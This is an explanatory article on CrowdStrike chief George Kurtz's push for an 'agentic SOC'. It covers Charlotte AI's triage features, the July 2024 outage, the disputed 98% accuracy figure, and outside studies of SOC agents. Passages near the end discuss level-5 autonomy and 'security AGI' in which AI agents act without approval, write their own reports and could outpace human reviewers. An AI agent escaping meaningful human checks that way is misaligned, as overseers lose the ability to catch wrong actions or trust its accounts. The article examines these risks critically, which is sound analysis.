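# George Kurtz on the agentic SOC and autonomous AI security agents

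## What a security operations centre does, and Kurtz's route to AI agents, 2023 to 2024

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. George Kurtz, co-founder and chief executive of the American security company CrowdStrike, argues that AI should do most of this work under human direction, an arrangement he has called the "agentic SOC" since September 2025. Earlier, when CrowdStrike introduced its first AI assistant for security staff in 2023, he promised that analysts would become faster and more skilled. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers, which gave him other subjects to address.

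### From a suspicious login to a response

Suppose someone uses the correct password to sign in to an accounts clerk's work laptop at three in the morning, through the company's remote-access service, from a country the clerk has never visited. A few minutes later, the laptop runs a program that lists the other machines on the office network. Security software records both events, matches them against a rule or a statistical model, and raises a detection, which is an automatic alert that some activity may be malicious.

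The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the detection is a real threat (a "true positive") or a false alarm (a "false positive"), and how urgent it is. A tier-1 analyst, the most junior grade in the SOC, usually does this. The analyst checks whether the clerk is travelling and whether she ever runs that program. Most of this work is looking things up in several different systems. If the clerk is on holiday with her laptop, the analyst closes the case. If the answers look suspicious, the analyst passes the case to a more senior colleague, who investigates how the intruder got the password, which files they opened, and whether any other machine shows the same traces.

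The team can then respond by disabling the clerk's account, ending her open sessions and cutting the laptop off from the network, so that the intruder cannot use it to reach anything else. A mistake can stop one clerk from working or, if the team cuts off the payroll server, stop everyone from being paid. Much of the argument about AI in the SOC is over which people or software may take that step without asking first.

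Delay is harmful too, and security companies measure it against breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others. CrowdStrike (2024) put the average at 62 minutes for 2023, then the shortest on record. eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026* (2026) reports that the company's later figure for 2025 was 29 minutes. Both figures come from CrowdStrike, which has a commercial interest in promoting faster responses.

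CrowdStrike (2024) attributed the backlog of alerts to unfilled jobs and to older detection systems that apply the same generic rules to every customer and deliver the results in no useful order. Analysts then piece the evidence together by hand, tire of it, and miss things. This is a vendor's account of its customers' problems, but it is plausible, because a rule loose enough to catch a rare intruder also flags many legitimate users, such as employees on holiday, and someone has to check each alert. If a centre received 500 detections a day and each took ten minutes to check, the work would take 83 hours, but a team of six on eight-hour shifts would have only 48.

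One remedy is to pay somebody else. In managed detection and response (MDR), a vendor's own analysts handle the customer's detections; CrowdStrike's service of this kind is Falcon Complete. Another is an AI agent, which is software built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps with tools. An assistant could tell the analyst which countries the clerk has signed in from before. An agent could look that up unprompted, go on to examine the laptop, and cut it off if its permissions allowed. (Security vendors also use "agent" for the small monitoring program on each protected machine. CrowdStrike's other word for that program, "sensor", avoids the confusion.)

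### Kurtz and his company

Kurtz became known as a founder and chief executive of Foundstone, an early specialist in finding weaknesses in customers' systems, and later joined the investment firm Warburg Pincus, according to posts CrowdStrike publishes under his name. He co-founded CrowdStrike in 2011, and Warburg Pincus led its first funding round of $26 million. The company's main product, the Falcon platform, uses sensors on customers' laptops and servers to send data to CrowdStrike's cloud, and customers can add a growing range of paid modules. By April 2024 it protected 298 of the Fortune 500, according to the company's testimony in the House Homeland Security Committee's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), a congressional hearing transcript. Kurtz has a commercial interest in the SOC's future, because CrowdStrike sells AI agents and stands to gain if customers come to believe that security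 work needs them.

### Charlotte AI, the assistant

CrowdStrike announced Charlotte AI on 30 May 2023. Aragon Research's *Charlotte AI* (2023) lists Microsoft, Google and the security company SentinelOne as having announced comparable tools that March and April, and describes CrowdStrike's announcement as short on technical detail. CrowdStrike (2023) called Charlotte a "generative AI cybersecurity analyst", but at that point it was only a question-answering assistant in private preview. Users typed questions in ordinary language, and Charlotte answered them using the data in Falcon.

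In a blog post the same day, CrowdStrike (2023) gave examples of what users might ask. An executive preparing for a board meeting might ask whether the company was exposed to the notorious Log4j software flaw. A tier-1 analyst might ask which hacking groups target the company, and what to do about the machines they had reached. A few of the examples were instructions, such as to sweep all of a company's machines for known traces of an attacker. CrowdStrike also promised experts that Charlotte would automate data collection and other tedious tasks.

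Two passages in that post seem odd given what Kurtz said later. Under the heading "The Human in the Loop", CrowdStrike described how the AI could learn from its staff's past work, including tens of thousands of incidents that Falcon Complete analysts had handled. The phrase normally means that a person must approve an action before it happens. The post also said that AI does well at chess, where the rules are fixed, but struggles with driving, where other people keep breaking the rules. CrowdStrike wrote that hacking "is very similar to driving", so AI needed human expertise to keep up. Two years later, in CrowdStrike's *The Dawn of the Agentic SOC*, Kurtz used self-driving cars as his model of where security was heading.

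Kurtz made his own promises for Charlotte in September 2023 at Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's annual conference in Las Vegas. In *Welcome to Fal.Con 2023* (2023), a CrowdStrike post under his name, he complained that reading intelligence reports, filtering data and chasing vulnerabilities fill an analyst's day, and wrote that Charlotte's workflows "promise to turn an 8-hour day of activity into 8 minutes". He expected attackers to use generative AI too, and breakout times to shrink as a result. He was more restrained on stage, where, according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2023* (2023), he spoke of making analysts "two or three times more productive" and of raising a tier-1 analyst to tier 3, because security staff are scarce, expensive and hard to keep.

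The two promises are consistent if the sixtyfold gain, from eight hours to eight minutes, applies to only part of an analyst's job. Speeding up about half of the work by that much would double the analyst's output, and speeding up two thirds of it would triple the output. Kurtz did not say this explicitly. The eight-minute figure came from a demonstration. When an interviewer asked whether the demonstration was genuine, Kurtz answered that what the company had shown "exists today; it's delivering value", according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz on transforming cybersecurity with AI* (2023), a write-up of a video segment that CrowdStrike sponsored. CrowdStrike described Charlotte as still in private preview at the time, so few outsiders could check.

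In the same interview, Kurtz said Charlotte was meant to give analysts CrowdStrike's knowledge and the means "to actually do work". Asked about calls to slow AI development, he replied that attackers were already using the technology and defenders had to as well. By the following April, the company had released Charlotte more widely, and CrowdStrike (2024) still described it as a "force-multiplier" for human teams.

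### The outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike updated its sensors in two ways. It released new sensor code in stages, after extensive testing, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It also sent out "Rapid Response Content", data describing patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for, ten to twelve times a day and to every customer at once. Because this content was not program code, CrowdStrike did not treat it as code.

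The faulty update was of the second sort. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error to February, when the company added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because all the content that used the template had a wildcard, meaning "accept anything", in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read that input. On 19 July, one new piece of content required a specific match in field 21. CrowdStrike's checking program passed it because the program was written on the assumption that 21 inputs would be present. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value, which was past the end of its list in memory, and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

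CrowdStrike did not test the new content on an actual sensor before release. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on a stress test from March, its trust in the checking program, and four earlier successful releases. It sent the file out at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, though Kurtz afterwards remembered this as "within an hour". The withdrawal did not fix machines that had already crashed. At first someone had to restart each one by hand and delete the file, and the company did not have an automated method until 22 July. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online a week after that.

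Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows devices. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. At the House Homeland Security Committee's hearing in September, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix of $5.4 billion in losses. The committee had asked for Kurtz, but its *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024) records that the company sent Adam Meyers, its head of counter-adversary operations, instead.

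The committee's chairman, Mark Green, asked Meyers whether an AI or a person had decided to launch the update. Meyers replied that AI was not responsible and that the release followed a standard process. CrowdStrike has also said that the faulty content was separate from the AI models in its sensor. So the outage was caused by an ordinary software error, not by AI, and an automatic distribution system spread the error to a very large number of machines before anyone could stop it.

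CrowdStrike changed that system and now tests new content on its own machines, then releases it to customers who volunteered as early adopters, and only then makes it generally available. At each stage it watches for crashes or a surge of false alarms. It also added the missing checks on the number of inputs. Although CrowdStrike sells itself on speed, customers can delay updates further or refuse them. Meyers told the committee that CrowdStrike cannot overrule them, and that those who wait go without the latest information on threats.

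In an undated blog post, the security practitioner Bassill connects the July 2024 outage with AI. He argues that the structural risk is greater when many organisations depend on one vendor's intelligent agents than when they depend on one vendor's conventional tools, and he urges them to build defences before "the AI version of this incident arrives". The outage supports part of his argument, because it showed how widely a single vendor's mistake can spread. But it involved a mismatched input field, so it does not show whether AI agents would make such a mistake more likely or harder to undo.

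### Fal.Con 2024

Two months after the outage, more than 6,000 people came to Las Vegas for Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's conference. Kurtz devoted his keynote on 17 September to resilience. He thanked customers and partners and introduced "resilient by design", a framework under which CrowdStrike would make resilience the foundation of everything it does, adapt to the needs of different industries, and keep learning from experience. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, joined by video. Forrester's *CrowdStrike Holds Its Fal.Con Conference As It Tries To Move On* (2024) reports that customers welcomed the thanks, but that the company had yet to explain how it would put the framework into practice.

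Kurtz seems to have said little or nothing about AI agents. The account of the keynote that CrowdStrike (2024) published under his name does not mention AI, and the report by VentureBeat (2024) covers resilience, cloud security, licensing and financing. The company's main press release of the week (CrowdStrike, 2024) quoted him on complexity and the benefits of a single platform.

Elia Zaitsev, the chief technology officer, made the AI announcements on the third day, after many attendees had gone home. Forrester's analysts considered them the biggest innovations of the conference. They included a preview of automated triage, in which Charlotte would examine each new detection, classify it as a true or false positive, give a confidence level, recommend closing it or passing it to an analyst, and explain its reasons. These steps make up the tier-1 analyst's whole task in the example of the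 clerk's laptop.

Customers would choose how much happened automatically after Charlotte's verdict. Zaitsev, in SiliconANGLE's *New enhancements from CrowdStrike leverage AI in cybersecurity to strengthen analyst efficiency* (2024), another write-up of a sponsored segment, described Charlotte drafting a script of actions and asking the analyst, "would you like me to take it, yes or no?" That kept a human in the loop in the usual sense, but CrowdStrike also planned to let customers choose in advance which classes of detection Charlotte would handle, and to feed its verdicts into Falcon Fusion, the company's workflow tool, which would determine the next step. CrowdStrike's *Fal.Con 2024* (2024) advertised more than 300 ready-made actions for that tool. A person would still write the rule, but nobody would need to approve each case. CrowdStrike called all this the "AI-native SOC", and launched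 the triage feature as "agentic" only in 2025.

Kurtz's own remarks that autumn were close to those of the year before. In SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz discusses the future of cybersecurity* (2024), also from a segment that CrowdStrike paid for, he said generative AI could compress eight hours of work into ten minutes; the year before, he had said eight minutes. He went a little further in October, before an audience of firms that resell and install security products. In an interview that appears in Channelweb's *CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz on ‘incredible’ partner response* (2024), he told them that Charlotte "isn't just a chatbot" and could do work on customers' behalf. He said the resellers' opportunity lay in "SOC transformation", which meant replacing both the old tools and the procedures around them. Few customers had a budget for AI security projects, he said, so "we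 have to create the business case".

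## Charlotte AI starts to act: triage, bounded autonomy and the 98% figure, 2025

On 13 February 2025, CrowdStrike released Charlotte AI Detection Triage to customers, having previewed it at Fal.Con 2024. Until then Charlotte had mainly answered users' questions, but it now classified new detections without being prompted. CrowdStrike advertised the feature as over 98% accurate and said it saved customers more than 40 hours of manual work a week on average.

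### How Detection Triage works

The first version handled endpoint detections, which come from laptops, servers and similar machines. In the clerk's laptop example, it would have examined the program that listed other machines on the network. That April, CrowdStrike extended it to suspicious sign-ins and other identity detections. According to CrowdStrike (2025), Charlotte gives each detection a priority level as well as the verdict and recommendation promised in the preview.

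The launch announcements did not list the data behind a verdict. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of it, though the paper is by CrowdStrike researchers and describes a later research model, not the 2025 product. The model receives a record of the program that set off the detection, including its file name, location and the exact command that started it, with the same details for the program that launched it and the one before that. The record also includes how common the activity is at that customer and elsewhere, the sensor's severity rating, the known attack technique the activity resembles, and any analyst notes on related detections.

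In one of their examples, the sensor had flagged "process injection", a way of hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program. The program was PowerPoint. A standard Windows service had launched it in the normal way, and the activity was common both at that customer and worldwide. The model classified the detection as harmless. A second model, which reads the first one's reasoning and estimates the chance that its verdict is right, gave this verdict a confidence of 0.99.

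After a verdict, Falcon Fusion workflows can cut a machine off from the network, add Charlotte's summary to a ticket, or send the case to a particular team depending on the risk. Charlotte can also close detections it classifies as low-risk.

CrowdStrike trained Charlotte on millions of triage decisions by the analysts of Falcon Complete, its managed service. These analysts handle tens of thousands of detections a day, and the company feeds what they learn back into Falcon. By April they were using Charlotte for their own triage, which CrowdStrike (2025) called a "powerful feedback loop". The loop should help Charlotte keep up with new attacks. But an analyst who sees Charlotte's verdict first may be inclined to accept it even when it's wrong, and if that decision becomes training data, Charlotte will learn to repeat the mistake.

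### Investigation and response, spring 2025

On 28 April, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco, CrowdStrike announced two features for the work that follows triage. Agentic Response generates and answers the questions an experienced analyst would ask, such as how the intruder got in and which other machines they reached. Agentic Workflows lets customers insert a language model as a step in a Fusion workflow. The customer picks the model, writes its instructions, and chooses its data and output format. In CrowdStrike's example, the workflow takes a triage result, determines from company policy whether to cut off the device, and drafts separate messages for executives, the SOC and customers.

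In CrowdStrike's press release (2025), Kurtz said Charlotte "actively investigates, reasons and responds autonomously within expert-defined guardrails". According to the company's more detailed description that day, however, Agentic Response would arrive "in the coming weeks", and after it had answered its first questions, an analyst had to prompt it to go further. Whether Charlotte responded to an attack by itself depended on the workflows the customer had built. Kurtz was therefore describing what customers could build with the new features, which was more than the features did when first switched on.

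That week he also told theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video service and a paid media partner of the conference, that agents could look into incidents and summarise them "without necessarily all the prompting" (SiliconANGLE, *The rise of agentic AI*, 2025). He again raised attackers' use of AI, which he said left companies less time to fix weaknesses: "Security really is a function of time." But he also said "we're still in the early innings", with everyone still working out how to use AI and keep control of their data. His description of the market was more cautious than the press release's description of the product.

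### Bounded autonomy

CrowdStrike calls this arrangement "bounded autonomy", meaning that agents act alone only within limits the customer has set. Cristian Rodriguez, a CrowdStrike field chief technology officer, listed some of the settings in Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency*. Customers can choose how confident Charlotte must be before its verdict counts, control which workflows run, and adjust its role to the risk they will accept. With Agentic Workflows, they also define which data a model can access and when it acts.

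According to CrowdStrike's 2026 product page, Charlotte takes no automated response actions by default, and its ready-made agents only produce information, summaries and recommendations. An authorised member of the customer's security team has to configure anything more, and can let an action run without approval or require approval each time, with different rules for different systems. One customer might let Charlotte close only the false positives it is most confident about, while another might also let it disconnect any employee's laptop immediately but require approval before it acts on the payroll server. CrowdStrike also provides logs of each agent's actions, a way to restore an earlier version of an agent, and usage caps.

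At the February launch, CrowdStrike wrote that analysts keep "control over final decisions". This is true when the customer requires approval for each action. When an action runs automatically, the person who wrote the rule did so without knowing about the particular case. CrowdStrike's April claim that the limits remove the "risk of overreach" is also too strong. Limits restrict what an agent may do, but they cannot make its verdict correct, so an agent allowed to disconnect laptops can disconnect the wrong one without exceeding its limits.

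Because the customer chooses the settings, its security team would have to take responsibility for a bad one. Responsibility is less clear when the customer's rule depends on a confidence score that CrowdStrike calculates. If the score becomes less reliable, a sensible threshold can become dangerous without the customer changing it. Neither the product page nor CrowdStrike's data sheet for Charlotte specifies who bears the cost if an automated action does damage.

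Something like this happened to Khanna and colleagues' research model. SOC analysts told the team they would be comfortable closing detections automatically if 98% of the closed ones were harmless. The team set the confidence threshold to reach 98% on two weeks of detections, but the figure fell to 90.8% on the following week's. At that rate, for every 1,000 harmless detections, the model would correctly close 648 and would also close about 66 real threats. The researchers recommended continued monitoring and periodic recalibration. *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, a CrowdStrike blog post about the research, nevertheless reports the 98% target as the model's precision on that final week of test data.

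### The 98% and the 40 hours

According to a footnote in the launch release, the advertised 98% is the share of Charlotte's triage decisions that match those of Falcon Complete's analysts. These analysts work for CrowdStrike, and their team's past decisions were used to train Charlotte. They are experienced and a reasonable standard, but when Charlotte agreed with a wrong decision, it counted as a success. The footnote does not give the number of detections in the test, how many were real, or how many of the disagreements were missed attacks. CrowdStrike still advertised the figure in 2026, with the same explanation.

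The missing details matter because most detections are harmless. In a made-up example, a SOC receives 1,000 detections, of which 50 are real attacks. A system that labeled everything harmless would catch no attacks and still be 95% accurate. A system with 98% accuracy makes 20 errors. If it errs equally often on real and harmless detections, it misses one attack and raises 19 false alarms, a result most security teams would welcome. If all 20 errors are missed attacks, 40% of the attacks go undetected.

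| Illustrative system | Accuracy | Attacks missed, of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors spread evenly | 98% | 1 | 19 |
| All errors are false alarms | 98% | 0 | 20 |
| All errors are missed attacks | 98% | 20 | 0 |
| Calls everything harmless | 95% | 50 | 0 |

CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* (2026) makes a similar point about other people's numbers, warning that a score of 97% means little if the remaining 3% falls within a group of attack paths that an intruder can exploit together.

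Khanna and colleagues reported much more about their research model, which CrowdStrike trained on 388,336 detections that people had labelled. It reached 82.6% accuracy on 42,686 later detections. This does not refute the 98% figure, because it comes from a different model and different detections, which may have been harder, but it shows how much accuracy can depend on what goes into the test. The team also tested general-purpose models, without special training, on a sample of 1,000 detections. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 66.6% accuracy and recognised only 47% of the malicious detections.

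The 40 hours is an estimate too. CrowdStrike multiplied the average number of alerts Charlotte triaged by five minutes, Falcon Complete's estimate of the time an analyst needs for each. Forty hours a week is therefore equivalent to 480 alerts. The calculation assumes that an analyst would otherwise have checked every alert and that nobody spends time checking Charlotte's work. Rodriguez was also less precise about the figure, promising savings of "up to" 40 hours, while the press release said "more than" 40 on average.

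Five minutes could be too low, however. Khanna and colleagues put the time for reviewing a detection at about an hour, though they may have had a fuller review in mind. A customer who wants to know how much time Charlotte saves would do better to time its own analysts before and after adopting it.

### CyberSOCEval

In September 2025, CrowdStrike and Meta released CyberSOCEval, a public set of tests for language models in security work. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks. The malware analysis task has 609 multiple-choice questions about records of what malicious programs did when run in a sealed test environment. The threat intelligence task has 588 questions about 45 published reports on attackers and their methods. Language models drafted most of the questions, and security experts checked them.

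A question could have several correct options, and a model scored only if it selected exactly the correct ones. Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek got 23–34% of the malware questions right and 43–53% of the threat-intelligence questions. Random guessing would have scored about 0.6% and 1.7%. The malware scores were corrected after a Microsoft team found a bug in the code. Models that reason at length before answering gained less than they do in mathematics and programming, and the researchers suspected that developers had not trained them on enough security work.

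These scores are out of date, since even GPT-5 and Claude 4 came out too late for the researchers to include. *CyberSecEval 4* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests on the UK government's code pages, has results from April 2026, but for only 14 malware questions and 13 threat intelligence questions. GPT-5.4 got three and seven of them right, while the smaller and older GPT-5 mini got four and nine. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance, so the run cannot settle whether newer models have improved. Inspect Evals presents it as a check on its software, not as a ranking.

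CyberSOCEval also has little bearing on the 98% claim. It tested how well general-purpose models, not Charlotte, interpreted evidence that someone else had gathered. CrowdStrike announced it as covering incident response, but Deason and colleagues left incident response and triage to future work, partly because it is hard to define the "correct" priority for a threat without knowing the business. CrowdStrike has since argued, in *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), that useful tests need real data from each customer's environment. That is a fair point, but outsiders cannot easily check such tests.

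### Studies from outside CrowdStrike

Researchers from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University tested triage in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). They replayed recorded data from a four-day attack and drew 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of which belonged to the attack. An agent received one alert at a time and had to search the surrounding data before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. The team tried five common designs, from a single quick look to repeated investigations with a majority vote. Even the design that missed the fewest attack alerts missed 91 of them, or 40.4%. If that design had raised no false alarms, it would still have been 93% accurate across all 1,247 alerts.

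According to their records, this happened because the agents tended to treat an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own answer made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then used the same underlying model to build a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides whether the evidence is good enough. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, a large improvement for a modest amount of extra human work. It sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, while the earlier designs sent 8.5–14.0%. But the researchers did not test Charlotte, and they designed the system after studying failures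 on the same alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an intruder scanning a website. The result is good evidence that an agent's design matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that the miss rate would stay at 3.1% against other attacks.

Studies suggest that people who work in SOCs have been slower to hand over decisions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, summarises a field study of 45 analysts at one organisation who sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months. They most often asked what a command meant (31%), followed by requests for help with writing and editing text (22%). In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of several SOCs, most practitioners valued language models for repetitive work such as reports and summaries. A majority rejected them for core security decisions,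 including detection and incident analysis, and over-reliance was a central worry.

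## The agentic SOC keynote of September 2025 and the replies to it

Kurtz wants to hand far more over to AI agents than most of those practitioners would accept. He made his case on 16 September 2025 in a keynote to about 8,000 people at Fal.Con in Las Vegas, and again ten days later in a blog post.

### Kurtz's argument

Kurtz began with the attackers, telling the audience that generative AI had made them more sophisticated and more numerous, according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2025* (2025). In the blog post (CrowdStrike), he described malware that, once on a machine, queried language models for ways to survey it and then built scripts tailored to it. Attacks that once took weeks now took minutes or seconds, he wrote, while each analyst still worked on one threat at a time.

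Kurtz thought the SOC needed agents that "don't just assist — they reason, decide, and they act", with people in charge of a fleet of them, and that a better dashboard would not fix its problems.

"Seconds" describes the fastest intrusions. CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for 2025 gives an analyst enough time to approve disconnecting a laptop, unless the detection is waiting behind 200 others. Kurtz's argument from speed is therefore stronger for automating triage, which shortens the queue, than for removing human approval, because the approval itself would take too long only in the fastest attacks.

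### What CrowdStrike announced

Agents need data they can search quickly. CrowdStrike (2025) introduced the Enterprise Graph, which combines records from laptops, sign-in systems, cloud services and other sources into one connected model with a single query language. In the clerk's laptop example, an agent could start from the odd sign-in and follow links in the graph to the laptop, the program that ran on it and the machines it contacted.

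CrowdStrike also announced seven agents. Four of them work with its SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects and searches records from across a company.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Exposure Prioritization | Checks which software flaws an attacker could really exploit and ranks what to fix first |
| Malware Analysis | Examines suspicious files, compares their code with known malware and writes rules to detect the whole family |
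| Hunt | Searches constantly for signs of new threats and explains the findings |
| Search Analysis | Answers plain-language questions about security records |
| Correlation Rule Generation | Writes, tests and tunes detection rules |
| Data Transformation | Converts data so that different tools can use it |
| Workflow Generation | Turns a written description into an automated workflow |

In its press release, CrowdStrike (2025) credited these agents with "the judgment of an elite analyst". Most of them have narrower tasks, such as ranking, summarising or writing a rule for someone else to use. The Hunt Agent comes closest to working alone, but it too passes its findings to an analyst. None of the seven disconnects a laptop from the network or decides whether a detection is real. Charlotte's Detection Triage still handled triage, and CrowdStrike kept it in a separate paid module with Agentic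 Response. Customers with qualifying products would get monthly credits to try the rest, and could buy more. The press release presented the agents as available, but in a more detailed post that day CrowdStrike (2025) wrote that they "soon will be".

Another new product, Charlotte AI AgentWorks, lets customers build their own agents without programming. They describe the agent's task in ordinary language, choose its data, set limits on its behaviour, and test it before use. Agents from other companies can connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to tools and data.

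Google and Amazon also offer tools for building agents, so an interviewer from theCUBE (2025) asked Kurtz why anyone would choose CrowdStrike's. He answered that CrowdStrike had "the Reddit of security data": trillions of events a day from its sensors, ten years of threats labelled by Falcon Complete's analysts, its intelligence on attackers, and evidence from the breaches it investigates. He admitted that the company was partly lucky, because it had labelled the data before it knew generative AI was coming.

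Labelled data does seem to help. Khanna and colleagues' research model, which CrowdStrike trained on such data, was more accurate than the general-purpose models they tested. But this comparison does not show that rivals lack similar data, and VentureBeat (2025) noted that competitors with large threat datasets were also investing heavily.

In November, at Fal.Con Europe in Barcelona, CrowdStrike (2025) added Charlotte Agentic SOAR to coordinate the agents. SOAR stands for security orchestration, automation and response, and older SOAR tools run a fixed series of steps called a playbook. Forrester's *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream* (2022) explains that each step added to a playbook narrows the range of incidents it fits. A playbook for a malicious email, for example, might isolate the machine, check the file's reputation, delete the file and the email, and block the sender. Security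 teams struggled to get much value from more than five to ten playbooks.

With the new system, analysts set goals and limits, and the agents choose each next step based on what they have found, so they can handle cases for which nobody wrote a playbook. The drawback is that a team can't read an agent's steps in advance, as it can with a playbook, because they depend on the case. Limits on which actions the agent may take therefore matter more.

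### From level 0 to security AGI

Kurtz compared the development of security operations to that of self-driving cars, on a scale from 0 to 5. The middle column below follows theCUBE Research's *CrowdStrike’s Agentic Pivot and George Kurtz’s Security AGI Vision* (2025), and the last column applies each level to the clerk's laptop.

| Level | Description | The clerk's laptop |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | An analyst finds the odd sign-in by reading records |
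| 1 | Alerts that assist | Software raises a detection and an analyst does the rest |
| 2 | Partial automation | Software also looks up the clerk's earlier sign-ins |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy: AI triages, people supervise | AI judges the threat real and an analyst decides what to do |
| 4 | High autonomy: AI responds, people are optional | AI cuts off the laptop, and an analyst may step in |
| 5 | Full autonomy, from detection to reporting, at all hours | AI handles the whole case and writes the report |

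Kurtz placed most security operations at level 1 or 2. Survey results are loosely consistent with that estimate. SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* found that 42% of SOCs use AI tools without customising them, and that 69% still report their performance figures mostly manually. *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, from rival vendor Splunk, cites research in which 84% of organisations described their approach as AI-assisted or AI-augmented, not fully autonomous. Neither source uses Kurtz's scale, though, and "AI-assisted" could mean anything from level 1 to level 3.

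A SOC can also be at several levels at once. If a customer lets Charlotte disconnect employees' laptops but requires approval for the payroll server, its SOC is at level 4 for laptops and level 3 for payroll. The car industry's scale allows for this, because a level 4 car drives itself only under stated conditions, such as within a mapped city, while a level 5 car could drive anywhere. A security team would learn more from a list of the systems and actions it has handed to agents than from one level for the whole SOC.

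Beyond this, Kurtz's goal was "security AGI", which he told theCUBE would run itself, learn continuously and go "beyond what a human can do". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Kurtz's version would be confined to security, so it would not be general in the usual sense.

Kurtz did not predict when AGI in the wider sense would arrive, saying, "Is it three? Is it five? Is it 10? Who knows". He told the audience that security AGI would not arrive "anytime soon" and was not in any product about to ship. But in the interview that day, he said that CrowdStrike was "going to do it first". His definition of security AGI does not include a test for when a company has achieved it.

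### Full autonomy and human command

According to VentureBeat, Kurtz said at the conference, "We need full autonomy; it's not optional, it's foundational." He told theCUBE that security systems would eventually operate "without any human intervention". Yet in his blog post he promised that people would always command these systems, because machines "don't have accountability, don't feel consequences" and will not explain themselves to a board of directors. He wrote that only humans can set purpose, guardrails and values.

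These statements are compatible if approving an action and being responsible for a system are separate jobs. A factory owner is responsible for a machine that runs all night, though nobody approves each cut it makes. Similarly, a head of security could let agents disconnect any employee's laptop with no human in the loop, and still answer to the board when they disconnect the wrong one.

That person also needs a way to discover the agents' mistakes and stop them, and Kurtz's comparison with cars is less helpful here. He described a remote operator who looks after a fleet of Waymo's driverless cars and steps in when one gets stuck. A stuck car is easy to notice, but an agent that closes a real attack as a false alarm leaves the same record as one that closes a false alarm correctly. The agents in Tsegai and colleagues' experiments made this mistake repeatedly. To catch such errors, people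 would have to recheck a sample of closed cases, including those that nobody had questioned.

At level 5 the AI also writes the reports, so the person facing the board could be relying on the system's own account of what it did. Security AGI would make this worse. If it surpassed human analysts, they might be unable to tell a brilliant decision from a bad one, and if it kept learning, a system approved in January could behave differently by June. Kurtz did not address either problem in his post.

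People would still have to decide what the system is for and how much damage it may do to serve that purpose. A hospital, for example, would have to decide whether to shut down its network to stop an intruder if that meant postponing operations. SIRP, a vendor with its own autonomy scale, accepts in its *Autonomous SOC Manifesto* that level 5 may be technically achievable but argues that it raises fundamental questions about the place of human moral reasoning in a proportionate response. A hospital could settle some of these questions beforehand, though probably not all.

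This is important work, but a few executives, doctors and lawyers could do much of it. Somebody must answer for the system, as Kurtz argues, but that does not mean a company needs many security analysts.

CrowdStrike has since sounded less keen on full autonomy than Kurtz did. In a post promoting its managed service and consulting, it contrasted itself with the "many vendors" that "promote fully autonomous defenses", and stressed clean data, modern workflows and guardrails.

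### How analysts replied

Forrester accepted that the new agents could act, but wrote that they "aren't autonomous now" and that real autonomy was years away. Its review, *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2025* (2025), nevertheless advised security teams to start using agents straight away and predicted that self-driving cars would become the most common example in cybersecurity.

Montenegro (2025), in *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2025*, called the agentic SOC "a desirable destination" but the road to it "likely bumpy". He liked that CrowdStrike was starting with agents it had built itself, because a vendor can then limit the unpredictability of language models. He left open how people and agents would work together day to day, and whether customers would come to trust the arrangement. His employer, the Futurum Group, discloses that it does or has done paid work with many technology companies, including those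 in his article.

The most awkward finding for CrowdStrike came from theCUBE Research, which talked to customers at the conference and concluded that Charlotte "remains underutilized" and that most customers had not put it to work at scale. It gave no figure for Charlotte, so the extent of the underuse is unclear. But it had little reason to exaggerate, because it belongs to the same group as theCUBE, which was a paid media partner for Fal.Con, according to SiliconANGLE's *At CrowdStrike Fal.con, CEO George Kurtz says AI can help it become* (2025). The group says sponsors have no editorial control. Early in 2026, CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, told Computer Weekly that customers were running hundreds of thousands of custom automations a week (*CrowdStrike touts agentic SOC to tackle security woes*). These included patching, reporting and compliance checks, so the total is weak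 evidence of how many customers let agents handle attacks.

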